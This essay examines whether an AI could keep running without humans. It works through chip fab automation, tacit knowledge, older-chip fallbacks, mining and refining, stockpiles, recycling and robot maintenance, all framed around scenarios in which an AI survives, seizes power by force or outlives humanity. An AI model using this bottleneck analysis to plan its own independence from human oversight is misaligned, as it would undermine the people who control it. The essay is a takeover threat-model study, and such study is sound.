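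Running a chip fab still relies heavily on manual work and operators' experience, and workers record many tasks by hand, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. In a 2025 survey, 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix estimated how long automating it would take. Their answers averaged 8.23 years, or until late 2033, and about half said ten years.

The survey comes from a white paper by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, and Korean industry groups. In *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*, Shim blames the delay more on a lack of common standards than on technology. Equipment makers don't design their machines for robots, and more than 97% of spare-parts logistics doesn't suit robots. SEMI writes standards for the industry, so it has some interest in this diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, an AI that controlled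 the whole supply chain might automate faster than rival companies can, because it could impose a single standard. It would still have to modify thousands of existing machines.

Robots already do some fab maintenance. Lam Research, which makes etching machines, sells a mobile robot arm called Dextro that handles three maintenance tasks. It installs replaceable parts more than twice as accurately as people do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, says a leading customer has put one of the company's maintenance robots into a production fab. These robots work alongside technicians.

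Samsung has set up a team to develop robots for its fabs. Preventive maintenance will probably be the robots' first job, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026). Samsung plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using the robots in 2028, according to the Korean news report *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026). People still maintain the equipment, supply the parts and look after the buildings.

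Samsung (2026) has also announced that all its factories, including those that make phones, will be "AI-driven" by 2030. That needn't mean they will have no workers, but *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) describes unmanned fabs as a response to a dispute over bonuses. If so, fab owners may want to replace workers even where robots wouldn't raise output, because a strike can stop production. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three companies are working together on charging standards for fab robots.

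A partly automated fab might not run for long without people. A TSMC fab has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, according to Wccftech. Suppose a fab has 2,000, and each needs hands-on work once a month. If robots can do 95% of those jobs, 100 machines will be idle after a month without people. Production could stop well before then, because a fab may have only a few machines of some types.

Diagnosis is easier to automate because much of it happens on computers. SEMI describes an AI system that classifies defects and cuts the time to find their causes from days to hours. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that breaks an engineer's question into smaller tasks and uses databases and image classifiers to answer them. The agent worked reliably in a production setting. Another system, *SemiFA* (2026), combines images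 of defects with alarms and sensor readings from the machines and writes a report on the probable cause.

AI is also starting to help tune recipes and predict faults. According to NVIDIA, Samsung is building a system with more than 50,000 GPUs that will use data from its equipment and production lines to do both. An AI could probably take over most of this work before robots could do the maintenance, but it would still need someone to carry out its instructions.

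Equipment makers do some of the most specialized repairs. One of them, ASML, made €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales from maintenance and upgrades, according to heise online and ASML. The automated tracks that carry wafers also need engineers, and TSMC Arizona has advertised for one.

Starting a new production line takes still more people. Crews install the machines and connect them to gas, water and power. Engineers then run test wafers and adjust the recipes until the new line's chips match those from an existing one. TSMC is building 25 chip and packaging plants this year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year*. It has already sent out almost every Taiwanese team it can spare, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*.

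### The suppliers behind a fab

Even if robots did all of this, the fab would still depend on deliveries. It needs masks (the plates that carry the circuit patterns), light-sensitive coatings called resists, dozens of gases and chemicals, and a constant supply of spare parts. Quartz and other raw materials come from even further up the supply chain.

The hardest item to replace is probably ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog post by dnhkng, argues that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for 10 to 20 years. According to the post, the machine fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser, turning it into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Ordinary lenses absorb that light, so the machine focuses it with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML develops these optics with the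 German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and says it buys about 80% of its materials and parts from outside suppliers.

Closure is the share of its own inputs that a system can make, and it can be high without being much use. An EUV machine has roughly 100,000 parts. An AI that could make 99% of them would still lack about 1,000, and the machine might not work if any one of those were missing.

Materials can be just as hard to replace. According to dnhkng, Ukraine supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon before 2022, and approving a new chemical supplier takes two to three years. Part of that delay comes from commercial caution, which an AI might skip, but impure chemicals can ruin months of production.

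A stock of spare parts would keep a fab's machines running for a while. About 95% of the lithography machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 models, which date from the early 1990s. Keeping those running takes a lot of work, because their electronics are obsolete, some suppliers have stopped supporting them, and engineers who know them are retiring. ASML has spent about ten years redesigning components, recovering documents and reverse-engineering its own machines to keep them working until at least 2035. So the machines can last for decades, but only with a supply of new parts and people or AIs who understand how they work.

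### Could AI learn what fab workers know?

In a June 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee argued that running a fab depends on tacit knowledge. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, he said, the rest of humanity would need perhaps decades to restart the fabs. He said thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings one particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

Cotra gave two reasons why AI might not be stuck in the same way. First, automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies would already have trained AI on what the workers know. Second, AI might become so good at learning that it could work things out from textbooks and experiments. It would do the job badly at first, then improve by trial and error.

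TSMC's move to Arizona shows that knowledge of how to run a fab can be transferred to a new site. The company has a program for copying its processes from one fab to another, and AnandTech's *TSMC Offers a Peek at 'Global Gigafab' Process Replication Program* (2024) predicted that the program would help new fabs quickly match yields in Taiwan. In January 2025, soon after volume production began in Arizona, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the yield there was comparable to Taiwan's.

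But TSMC had its experts to help. According to dnhkng, American engineers spent 12 to 18 months in hands-on training in Taiwan, which TSMC probably wouldn't have paid for if its recipes and manuals were enough. Arizona is good evidence that experienced workers can teach newcomers within a few years, but it is little help in estimating how long newcomers would need if the experts were gone.

Samsung is closer to Lee's example, because it can't ask TSMC for help. It buys the same lithography machines and has thousands of its own experts, yet dnhkng gives yields of about 50% for Samsung's 3-nanometer chips in 2025 and over 90% for TSMC's. These figures are second-hand. Samsung also used a newer kind of transistor in those chips, so tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, money, machines and published research haven't been enough for Samsung to catch up.

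Low yield matters less for an AI that only wants to survive. At a 50% yield, it would need 1.8 times as many wafers as at 90% to make the same number of working chips. That could ruin a company competing with TSMC, but an AI with no competitors could tolerate it. The danger is that the fab yields no working chips because nobody can find out what is going wrong.

Cotra's first answer looks plausible. Lee questioned whether fab workers were the bottleneck, but TSMC's shortage of experienced teams suggests they partly are. Lam's chief executive also expects shortages of skilled labor as the industry expands into more countries. If expertise is scarce, recording it is more valuable, even though recording it is harder than automating routine work.

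Fab data is harder to get than Cotra's answer suggests. *SemiFA* notes that it is proprietary and takes specialized knowledge to interpret. TSMC and Samsung will probably train separate systems on their own records and keep them from rivals. An AI developed elsewhere wouldn't have that knowledge unless the chipmakers shared it or the AI stole it. The records may also show that a technician changed a setting but not why. Cameras and conversations with workers could fill some of those gaps, but only while the workers are there and willing to help.

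For the same reason, dnhkng argues that an AI that took power by force would lose access to tacit knowledge. It would lose much less if chipmakers had already trained AI to do these jobs.

Cotra's second answer is limited by how long chips take to make. Making one can take up to six months, so if a problem shows up only in the final tests, an AI could run about two rounds of experiments a year. Eight rounds, each depending on the last, would take four years, however quickly the AI could think. Inspecting wafers earlier can shorten some rounds. ASML has a machine with 25 electron beams that can reveal some defects up to six weeks before the electrical tests would. If every round were six weeks shorter, eight would take about three years.

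An AI could also test many recipes at once and choose its experiments better than people do. Many faults show up after a single step, so it could study those within hours. So decades seem too long for a highly capable AI with intact machines, complete records and working suppliers. In Lee's example, though, everyone at the suppliers has vanished too, so the AI would have to solve their problems at the same time and couldn't buy anything from them.

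### Would chips limit an automated economy?

Even if AI could do all this work, chips might still be so slow to make that they would hold back everything else. Readers raised this possibility in comments on the first part of Binder's series on the industrial explosion.

Chips take up a fairly small share of the economy in Binder's model because each one replaces so much human work. He assumes that matching a human brain takes about 1 petaflop per second (a quadrillion calculations a second), and that an eight-GPU server provides 30 petaflops per second. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes about 0.23 petaflops per second on average, and one server replaces about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling equipment, so at those figures it pays for itself in about a week.

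One commenter thought that doubling the production of leading-edge chips every year would be very hard with current technology, and that this might be the main limit on growth. Binder replied that his model estimates how fast an economy could grow if it were already organized for growth, and that such an economy could make up for slow chip production by starting more of it at once. The commenter wasn't convinced that extra spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings, even if not at the first.

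Binder acknowledged that he hadn't looked at chips in detail and that a larger sector in his data could contain a hidden bottleneck. A shortage of one kind of mirror would be easy to miss in figures for a whole industry. His estimate also depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. If it took 1,000 times as much as he assumes, a server would need about 20 years to pay for itself, far longer than most servers last. Binder agrees that this could slow growth considerably but expects the cost to keep falling.

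His argument assumes AI can already do every job, so it is little help in judging whether AI could learn to run a fab. It does suggest that chips needn't hold back growth for long afterward, unless the machines that make them prove unusually hard to copy.

### Falling back on older chips

Another commenter pointed out that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older generations of chips would be much easier to expand. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, without EUV. The table compares Nvidia's chips by rated power and peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The silicon figures assume each of the B200's two pieces of silicon measures about 800 square millimeters.

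| Chip | Released | Needs EUV? | Chips to match one B200 | Silicon needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2024 | Yes | 1 | 1× | 1× |
| H100 | 2022 | Yes | 2.3 | 1.2× | 1.6× |
| A100 | 2020 | No | 7.2 | 3.7× | 2.9× |
| V100 | 2017 | No | 18 | 9.2× | 5.4× |

An AI that went back to A100-generation chips would therefore need nearly three times as much electricity for the same work. A 100-megawatt data center would need 290 megawatts, and the solar field required to run it without fuel in Yuma would grow from 35 square kilometers to about 100. This would be expensive but feasible. Even the V100 needs less than ten times as much silicon, and in Binder's model the economy still doubles in just over two years when computing and robots both cost ten times as much as he expects.

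The comparison is rough. The newest chips gain even more from less precise arithmetic, and connecting seven chips takes more equipment than using one, but an AI could use the older manufacturing process to make a better-designed chip than the A100. When a trained model is running, the speed of a chip's memory often matters more than the speed of its arithmetic. About four of the faster-memory A100s match one B200 in memory speed, and together they use 1.6 times as much electricity.

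A fab that avoided EUV would still be complex. Chips of the A100's generation need some of the most advanced lithography machines that use ordinary ultraviolet light, and fabs have to print some layers in several passes, which adds masks and processing steps. The AI wouldn't need the EUV machine's tin droplets and mirrors, but it would still need lenses, lasers, resists and pure gases.

Much older chipmaking machines would be easier to copy, but their chips would be far less efficient. The 1999 version of Intel's Pentium III had about 28 million transistors, while the B200 has 208 billion, as many as about 7,400 Pentium IIIs. The Pentium III also ran at roughly half the speed, so doing the B200's work might take about 15,000 of them, drawing around 370 kilowatts instead of one kilowatt. The 100-megawatt data center would need 37 gigawatts.

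An AI wouldn't have to use such chips for everything. ASML estimates that machines like its PAS 5500 make around two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones. An AI could build a simple fab first to make sensors, motor controllers and power electronics, and save its existing GPUs for the work that needs them.

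## How much mining and materials processing must the loop include?

A fab without workers would still need wafers, gases, metals and chemicals, and today people mine, refine and deliver all of them. An AI that didn't try to grow could put off replacing those people by stockpiling materials, in some cases for decades. To run indefinitely, or to grow much, it would need its own mines and refineries.

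### A factory that copies itself

Closure is the share of its own inputs that a system can make. Engineers worked out the idea while designing a factory for the Moon at a NASA summer study in 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design. A 100-ton "seed" of mining robots, chemical plants, workshops and solar cells would land, spread out over a disk 120 meters wide, and make another 100 tons of the same equipment every year.

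The factory probably wouldn't make everything. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90–96% closure was attainable, with Earth supplying the rest. Engineers called the imports "vitamin parts", because a body also needs small amounts of things it can't make. They would be light items that are hard to produce, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The range is only a rough guide, because those studies looked at factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves.

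The remaining gaps are hard to close because the machines that make the missing parts need parts too. Suppose a factory lacks 1,000 parts, and making each missing part requires, on average, another *r* parts that the factory can't make either. The full list then has 1,000 / (1 − *r*) parts, which is 2,000 if *r* is 0.5 and 20,000 if *r* is 0.95. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath expected it to end because there are only so many kinds of parts and materials, but they didn't know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

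Scarce elements also make the last few percent expensive. The NASA team measured this by the mass of lunar soil that the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is an element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper. At 93% extraction, a kilogram of machinery that was 1% copper would require about 750 kilograms of soil. On Earth, where copper mines work ore of about 0.5%, it would require about two kilograms of ore.

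The factory can extract many elements from the same soil, so the scarcest one determines how much soil it needs. In every case the team tried, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery was enough for 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 for one designed around the 84 elements used in American industry. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90–95% closure and import the rest.

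The closure percentages are measured by mass, and chips weigh very little, so a factory could reach 95% closure without making any chips. The lunar factory could import its chips from Earth, but an AI would have no supplier if no people were left.

### Later designs still import the chips

According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), chips usually top the list of vitamin parts because a machine weighing several tons may make only a few ounces of chips at a time, a ratio of about 35,000 to one. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Borgue and Hein designed a small spacecraft using current and near-term technology. They estimated that it could copy 70% of its own mass but would have to bring the chips for its copies from Earth.

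*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a lunar industry that would import whole machines at first, then boxes of electronics, then only chips, and would eventually make the chips too. In the fastest scenario, 41 tons of equipment from Earth would be enough. If the Moon never made its own chips, imports would grow exponentially with the rest of the industry and become too expensive to launch within a few decades. The hardest part of the problem is getting robots to build lithography machines, and the plan assumes they will learn to do this as easily as people do.

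The other approach is to need fewer materials. In *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, Ellery (2025) starts from a short list of materials available on the Moon and bases the machinery on electric motors and the electronics on vacuum tubes. Tubes could control a simple machine but not run a modern AI. If a one-watt tube replaced each of the 208 billion transistors in one B200 chip, the tubes would draw 208 gigawatts.

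### When the last 5% runs out

Suppose a system makes 95% of its inputs and has a stock of the other 5%. If anything in that 5% is essential, the system will stop when the stock runs out.

At constant size, a ten-year stock lasts ten years. If the system doubles in size every year, its use of the stock doubles too. A stock that would last *N* years at the starting rate then lasts only

*T* = log₂(1 + *N* ln 2) years.

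| Stock, in years of use at the starting rate | Lasts at constant size | Lasts if the system doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 9 months |
| 10 | 10 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 | 100 years | 6.1 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 9.4 years |

For large stocks, storing ten times as much buys only about three more years of growth.

Even that is too generous for inputs that go mainly into new machines. Suppose a fleet of robots has to replace a tenth of its motor magnets each year. A ten-year stock then equals the number of magnets already in the fleet. Doubling the fleet in a year would use that many for the new robots alone, so with replacements the stock would run out in about 11 months.

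### Where the materials come from

A closed loop might need dozens of minerals. The US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) reports that in 2023 China produced 74 of the 77 mineral commodities in the agency's data. Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026) reports that the United States hasn't produced any primary gallium since 1987, which weakens Freitas and Merkle's use of American factories as proof that an industrial system can make everything it needs. Only the world economy, with its billions of people, has clearly achieved full closure.

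The table lists some of the inputs that would be hardest to do without. The copper figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), and the magnet figures come from its *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

| Input | What AI needs it for | Where it comes from | Who processes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for growing silicon crystals | 70–90% of crucible-grade quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Local plants, with some further processing overseas |
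| Copper | Cables, transformers, motors | About 40% comes from Latin America and the Caribbean | China has half the world's smelting capacity |
| Gallium | Power electronics, lasers | Mostly a by-product of bauxite, the ore of aluminum | China makes 99% of primary gallium |
| Rare-earth magnets | Robot motors | China mines about 60% of the rare earths | China does over 90% of the refining and makes almost 95% of the magnets |
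| Helium | Cooling wafers in fabs | Natural gas fields | Gas plants that separate and liquefy it |

Refining tends to be more concentrated than mining. China refines more than 90% of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths, according to the IEA. Part of the reason is that a refinery can cost from 20% to over 150% more to build outside the dominant country. The IEA also reports that refining gallium to very high purity relies on only one or two specialized equipment suppliers. An AI that had automated its mines would still need refineries and a way to replace the companies that equip them.

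Refineries also depend on one another. Many use sulfuric acid, including those that process copper, lithium and rare earths, so the IEA describes it as an important bottleneck. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted sulfur supplies, and in May China restricted exports of the acid. For some minerals, acid became a larger cost than energy. Most sulfur comes from processing oil and gas, so an AI that ran entirely on solar power would need another source, such as the fumes from copper smelters.

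Gallium would add bauxite processing to the loop. Bauxite, the main ore of aluminum, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, so a kilogram of gallium takes at least 20 tons of ore. Aluminum producers already process that ore for its aluminum, but an AI that wanted only gallium would have to process it for the gallium alone.

### Mines without drivers

Some large open-pit mines already haul most of their ore without drivers. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks, drills and trains in Western Australia from a control center in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. In May 2025, the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia introduced 100 driverless electric trucks. In some underground mines, operators steer the loaders by remote control from the surface, which is safer but still requires human labor.

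People still do most of the hands-on work at mines. They repair trucks, change tires, load explosives into drill holes, mend conveyor belts and clear blocked crushers. A few operators can run a smelter or refinery from a control room, but crews still have to go in to replace pumps, clean tanks and reline furnaces. Driving the same private road all day is much easier to automate than clearing a crusher, which can jam in many different ways.

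In his conversation with Cotra, Lee argued that robots might do 99% of many jobs such as mining, logging, and climbing telephone poles to replace cables, but that someone would have to be on site for the rest. If AI needs something from a mine in Chile, he said, somebody has to be at that mine. The sites are too scattered for one crew to cover. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about 4.4 full-time workers, so 10,000 remote sites would need 44,000 people even if they had almost nothing to do.

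Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, raised the related problem that companies have less reason to automate obscure suppliers than fabs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this, since they could work in mines without anyone having to design a special machine for each one.

### Cheap but indispensable

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that natural resources alone wouldn't prevent very fast growth. In his analysis of what American industries buy from one another, mining is about 1% of output. If mining became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by only about 9%.

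Lee and Binder can both be right, because a cheap input can still be essential. According to the IEA, rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and tripling their price would add 0.1% to its cost. But when China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers couldn't get enough and had to cut production or stop it temporarily.

An average for the whole mining industry can easily hide a problem like this, because all the primary gallium produced worldwide in 2025 was worth only about $520 million at American import prices.

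Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone who had lost a job to automation could do the remaining tasks. This works only in an economy that still has people, so it doesn't help an AI pass Cotra's test, in which everyone has died and one task in 20 goes undone.

Low costs do mean that the AI could afford to mine very inefficiently. At Binder's example price of $30,000 per robot, stationing ten robots at each of 10,000 sites would cost $3 billion, far less than AI companies already spend on data centers. Whether robots can do the last 1% at all therefore matters much more than whether it would be economical.

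Mines also have to work poorer ore as they use up the best deposits. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%, and halving the grade roughly doubles the cost of mining each ton of metal. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large as today's would be mining copper at about 0.15%, with 3.3 times as much equipment per ton. Below about 0.1%, most copper atoms are in ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical equipment before grades fall that low. Binder finds that poorer ores would lengthen the economy's doubling time only from about 10.6 months to 10.8 over the first several doublings.

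Oil is the exception, since Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would slow growth but not stop it. An AI that only kept a few data centers running would not face these limits.

### Stockpiles and recycling

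Cheap materials are often cheap to store. Schnebele estimates that American companies used about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025 and ended the year with 3,400 kilograms in stock. At that rate, the stock would last about 65 days. A ten-year supply would cost about $110 million at 2025 import prices and take up about 32 cubic meters. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year.

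China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. American companies still used slightly more gallium in 2025 than in 2024, and imports more than doubled, presumably because other countries were still selling. The companies didn't need a large stockpile, but an AI on its own would have no other countries to buy from.

An AI with a working fab could postpone quartz mining, silicon refining and crystal growing by storing finished wafers. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need 9,000 new processors a year if its GPUs failed at 9% a year, the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training. If each wafer yielded 15 processors, a hundred years' supply would be 60,000 wafers, weighing about eight tons. Even if the memory chips needed ten times as much silicon as the processors, the total would be under 100 tons. The wafers might need cleaning after decades in storage. If the site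 doubled in size every year, though, the same stock would last just over three years.

Some materials can't be stored for long. Liquid helium gradually boils away unless a machine keeps cooling it, and many light-sensitive resists used in fabs expire within about a year. An AI would have to make or recapture these materials from the start.

Recycling could make the other stocks last longer. If a system recovers a share *r* of a material each time its machines wear out, the stock lasts 1 / (1 − *r*) times as long. At 10%, about today's average rate for key energy minerals, that is only 1.1 times. The IEA expects the average to approach 20% by 2040 under current policies. At 90%, a stock would last ten times as long, and at 99%, a hundred times. An AI might reach such rates more easily than people do, because it would own all its machines and know what was in them. The United States currently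 recovers no gallium from discarded products, although one plant reprocesses factory waste.

Recycling can't eliminate the need for new quartz crucibles, which silicon crystal growers can use only once, and even perfect recycling would only keep a system at its current size. Turning old machines back into usable metal also takes smelters and refineries. An AI that didn't expand its infrastructure might therefore manage without mines for a long time, but it would need refineries much sooner.

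## Who would repair the robots?

An AI that had automated its data centers, power plants, fabs and mines would depend on the robots working in them. In Cotra's sketch of self-sufficient AI, "swarms of robots" maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. Something would also have to maintain the robots, because their motors, gears, batteries and chips wear out.

### What breaks

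Hands and forearms seem to be the weakest parts of a humanoid. The robot maker Figure ran its Figure 02 model for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading sheet metal onto welding fixtures. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the forearm failed most. It has many moving parts in a small space, which makes it hard to keep cool. In its next model, Figure removed a circuit board from the wrist, along with the cables that moved with the wrist.

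In mid-2025, Liao and Wang reported in *Tesla halts Optimus robot production plans as hardware woes mount* that Optimus robots had overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries. TrendForce cites insiders who said Tesla had built up a stock of Optimus bodies with no hands or forearms. Tesla may have fixed some of these problems since.

Touch sensors are fragile too. Newman (2026) writes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but that none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

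Joints wear out at very different rates. Reflex Robotics wants its joints to last 20 million bends, according to a Life.ru summary of an *Economist* article (2026). Figure's robots took about 1.2 million steps in their 1,250 hours. If a knee bends once every two steps, 20 million bends would take about 42,000 hours, or nearly six years at 20 hours a day. A wrist that bent every two seconds would reach that number in 18 months.

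Failures can also set off other failures. The trade article *Reliability is the defining challenge for the next generation of robotics* (Electronics360, 2026) points out that mechanical wear, electronic stress, sensing and control all affect one another. For example, a worn gear might make an arm miss its target, and the motor might then overheat from making constant corrections. If a repairer replaced only the motor, the new one would soon overheat too.

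### How often robots fail

Figure describes its hardware failures at BMW as "minimal" but doesn't say how many there were. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, has more experience. Its robots have worked for over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility assumes that the next version of Digit will last five years, and it should work more than 20 hours a day (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). Over five years, that would be about 36,500 hours per robot, so the whole fleet has so far worked for less than two of these planned lifetimes.

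Agility's earlier robots may not have lasted five years. In 2025 the company wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, most of which is robots. The investor Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, guesses that it was retiring older robots early, though the company's filing doesn't say so.

Public trials are usually too short to reveal much about wear. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes two Xiaomi humanoids sorting parts in a factory for an eight-hour shift with no reported malfunctions. If a fleet runs for a total of *T* hours without a failure, and failures are random, we can be 95% confident only that the average time between failures is more than about *T*/3. For Xiaomi's 16 robot-hours, this lower bound is about five hours. Showing that robots average at least 1,000 hours between failures would take about 3,000 failure-free robot-hours.

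Industrial arms have a much longer record than humanoids. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, was skeptical of manufacturers' claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. Even if those figures are right, they aren't lifespans. If a thousand new arms ran for 100 hours each and one failed, the average would be 100,000 hours between failures, but that wouldn't show how reliable the arms would be in their tenth year. Arms also work in easier conditions than humanoids, because they are bolted down and repeat the same movements.

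Amazon has deployed over a million warehouse robots, according to *Where autonomy works* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. People can evidently keep a very large fleet working, at least when the robots are fairly simple. They are also starting to develop repair services for humanoids. *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs* (James, 2026) describes one example.

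### The maintenance load

The maintenance load, *m*, is the number of hours of repair work that a fleet generates for each hour it operates. If a robot runs for *F* hours between failures and each repair takes *r* hours of work, then

*m* = *r* / *F*.

If robots do all the repairs, then for each hour the fleet operates, *m* hours go to repairs and 1 − *m* hours are left for other work. The *m* hours include repairs to the repair robots, because their working hours count as part of the fleet's operating hours.

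If each robot fails once every 100 hours and takes eight hours to repair, *m* is 0.08, so 92% of the fleet's work is useful. As *m* approaches 1, the robots spend nearly all their time repairing one another. Above 1, they break down faster than the fleet can fix them.

| Hours between failures | Useful share with 2-hour repairs | With 8-hour repairs | With 24-hour repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 20% | None: the fleet collapses |
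| 25 | 92% | 68% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 92% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.6% |

A broken robot also does no work until it is repaired. If one repairer starts on it immediately, the fleet's useful output is (1 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) of what it would be if nothing broke. That is 85% when *m* is 0.08 and 61% when *m* is 0.24. Waiting for spare parts would lower output further.

Agility's figures give a rough estimate of *m* for a real humanoid. The company expects to spend about $15,000 a year per robot on software and maintenance, according to Sankar. If all of that paid for technicians at an assumed $50 an hour, it would buy 300 hours of work. *m* would then be about 0.04 for a robot working 20 hours a day and about 0.14 for one working a single weekday shift. Some of the money must go to software and parts, which would make *m* lower. But the $15,000 is a forecast by a company that wants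 to sell robots, so it may be too low, which would make *m* higher.

Those hours are for human technicians, and robots may be much slower. If robots took ten times as long, an *m* of 0.08 would become 0.8, and a fleet that people could maintain with little labor would barely be able to maintain itself.

Some repairs might also be beyond the robots. If they can't fix a share *u* of breakdowns, each robot works for an average of *F*/*u* hours before it breaks down for good. With a breakdown every 100 hours and *u* at 1%, that is 10,000 hours, or about 16 months at 20 hours a day. At 0.1%, it is almost 14 years, by which time the robot would probably have worn out anyway. An AI with no people left could manage with slow repairs as long as its robots could fix nearly every breakdown.

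### Replacing worn-out robots

A fleet of *N* robots that each last *L* years needs *N*/*L* new ones a year to stay the same size. A million robots that last three years need about 333,000 replacements a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so output would have to rise about 21-fold to maintain that fleet. If the robots lasted five years, it would have to rise 12.5-fold.

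Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI is the most detailed look at how quickly output could grow. Its projections for 2030 assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money is not a constraint.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Possible annual output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
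| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | None given |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from historical comparisons only |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to the future because growth is starting from a tiny base and most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière also looked at past surges in demand. American fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases they consider most comparable, a surge multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying those multipliers to humanoids gives 10–30 million a year by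 the end of 2030, which is more than their study of factories and parts supports.

Building new factories causes the first delay. In China, companies can build one in six to nine months at best, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, but converting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Most of 2028 would go to building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030.

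Gears are the next limit on robot production. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for strength, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Planetary reducers are one type used in humanoids. The world makes about three million of them a year, and each robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six, so output is limited to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if all planetary reducers are used for humanoids. The supply of a second type of reducer sets the same limit. A third type would allow one million humanoids a year, and torque sensors and precise position sensors would allow 1.25 million. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

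Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, since their tolerances are in micrometers rather than nanometers and they don't need clean rooms.

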